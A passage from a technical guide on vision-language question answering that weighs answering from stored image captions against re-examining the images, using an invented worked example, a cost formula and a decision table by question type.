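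This arrangement keeps the most evidence for the person checking. The log can contain the caption, the words the reader model relied on, the question that led to a second look and the VLM's reply. The person can compare all of these with the image.

The weak point is deciding when to look at the image again. In an invented example, a system gets 1,000 questions. The captions support the right answer to 750 and a wrong answer to 50, and lack the information needed for the other 200. The reader model recognises that the information is missing for 140 of those 200 and guesses on the other 60, getting 20 right. With captions only, the system answers 770 questions correctly and 90 incorrectly, and declines 140.

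Now suppose the system sends those 140 questions to a VLM with the images, and the VLM answers 90% correctly. The total rises to 896 right answers, and the system has opened only 140 images. But the number of wrong answers also rises by 14, to 104, from the VLM's mistakes. For the other 90 wrong answers, the system never opened the image. Fifty came from false captions that seemed to answer the question, and 40 were guesses that the reader model didn't flag as guesses.

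A builder can reduce the 40 with the quotation check, but only the image can reveal the 50. When an error would be serious, the system should therefore check the image before anyone acts on an answer, even if the caption seems clear. Sending the VLM the question without the earlier answer also helps, because the VLM then isn't just being asked to agree.

The system also can't look at the image again if the caption is too vague for a text search to find it. Storing an image embedding with the caption gives the system another way to find the image.

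### Choosing an arrangement

The decision takes five steps:

1. Find out whether the system may keep the images. If privacy rules or storage limits require deleting them, the captioner should answer all foreseeable questions before that happens.
2. List the questions the application has to answer, and mark those that the captioner's prompt can already ask about.
3. Test a few hundred questions with captions, with images and with second looks, using the application's own models. Count wrong answers and declined questions separately.
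4. Estimate what a wrong answer costs and what it costs to process an image.
5. Choose an arrangement for each kind of question, since one system can use several.

The fourth step allows a simple calculation. Let e_c be the error rate with captions, e_i the error rate with images, L the cost of a wrong answer and k the extra cost of using the image. Direct image access is worthwhile when

(e_c − e_i) × L > k.

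Suppose captions lead to wrong answers 8% of the time and images 3%, and using the image costs one extra cent per question. If a wrong answer costs 20 dollars, using the image avoids an average of one dollar in errors per question, so it is worth the extra cent. If a wrong answer costs ten cents, the image avoids only half a cent in errors, and the caption is the better choice. Rare but serious errors need a separate calculation, because an average over all questions can hide them.

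The table starts with the facts that captions usually keep and ends with those they most often lose. It is a starting point for testing, because none of these studies compares all three arrangements on the same questions. "Known in advance" means that the captioner's prompt can ask for the fact. "A second look" in the last column means checking the image before anyone acts on the answer.

| Kind of question | Known in advance? | An error costs little | An error costs a lot |
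|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scene, main objects | yes | caption only | caption with second look |
| | no | caption only | caption with second look |
| Printed text, names, figures | yes | caption only | caption with second look |
| | no | caption with second look | direct image access |
| Counts, positions, small details, states of objects | yes | caption only, if it passes the test in step 3 | direct image access |
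| | no | caption with second look | direct image access |
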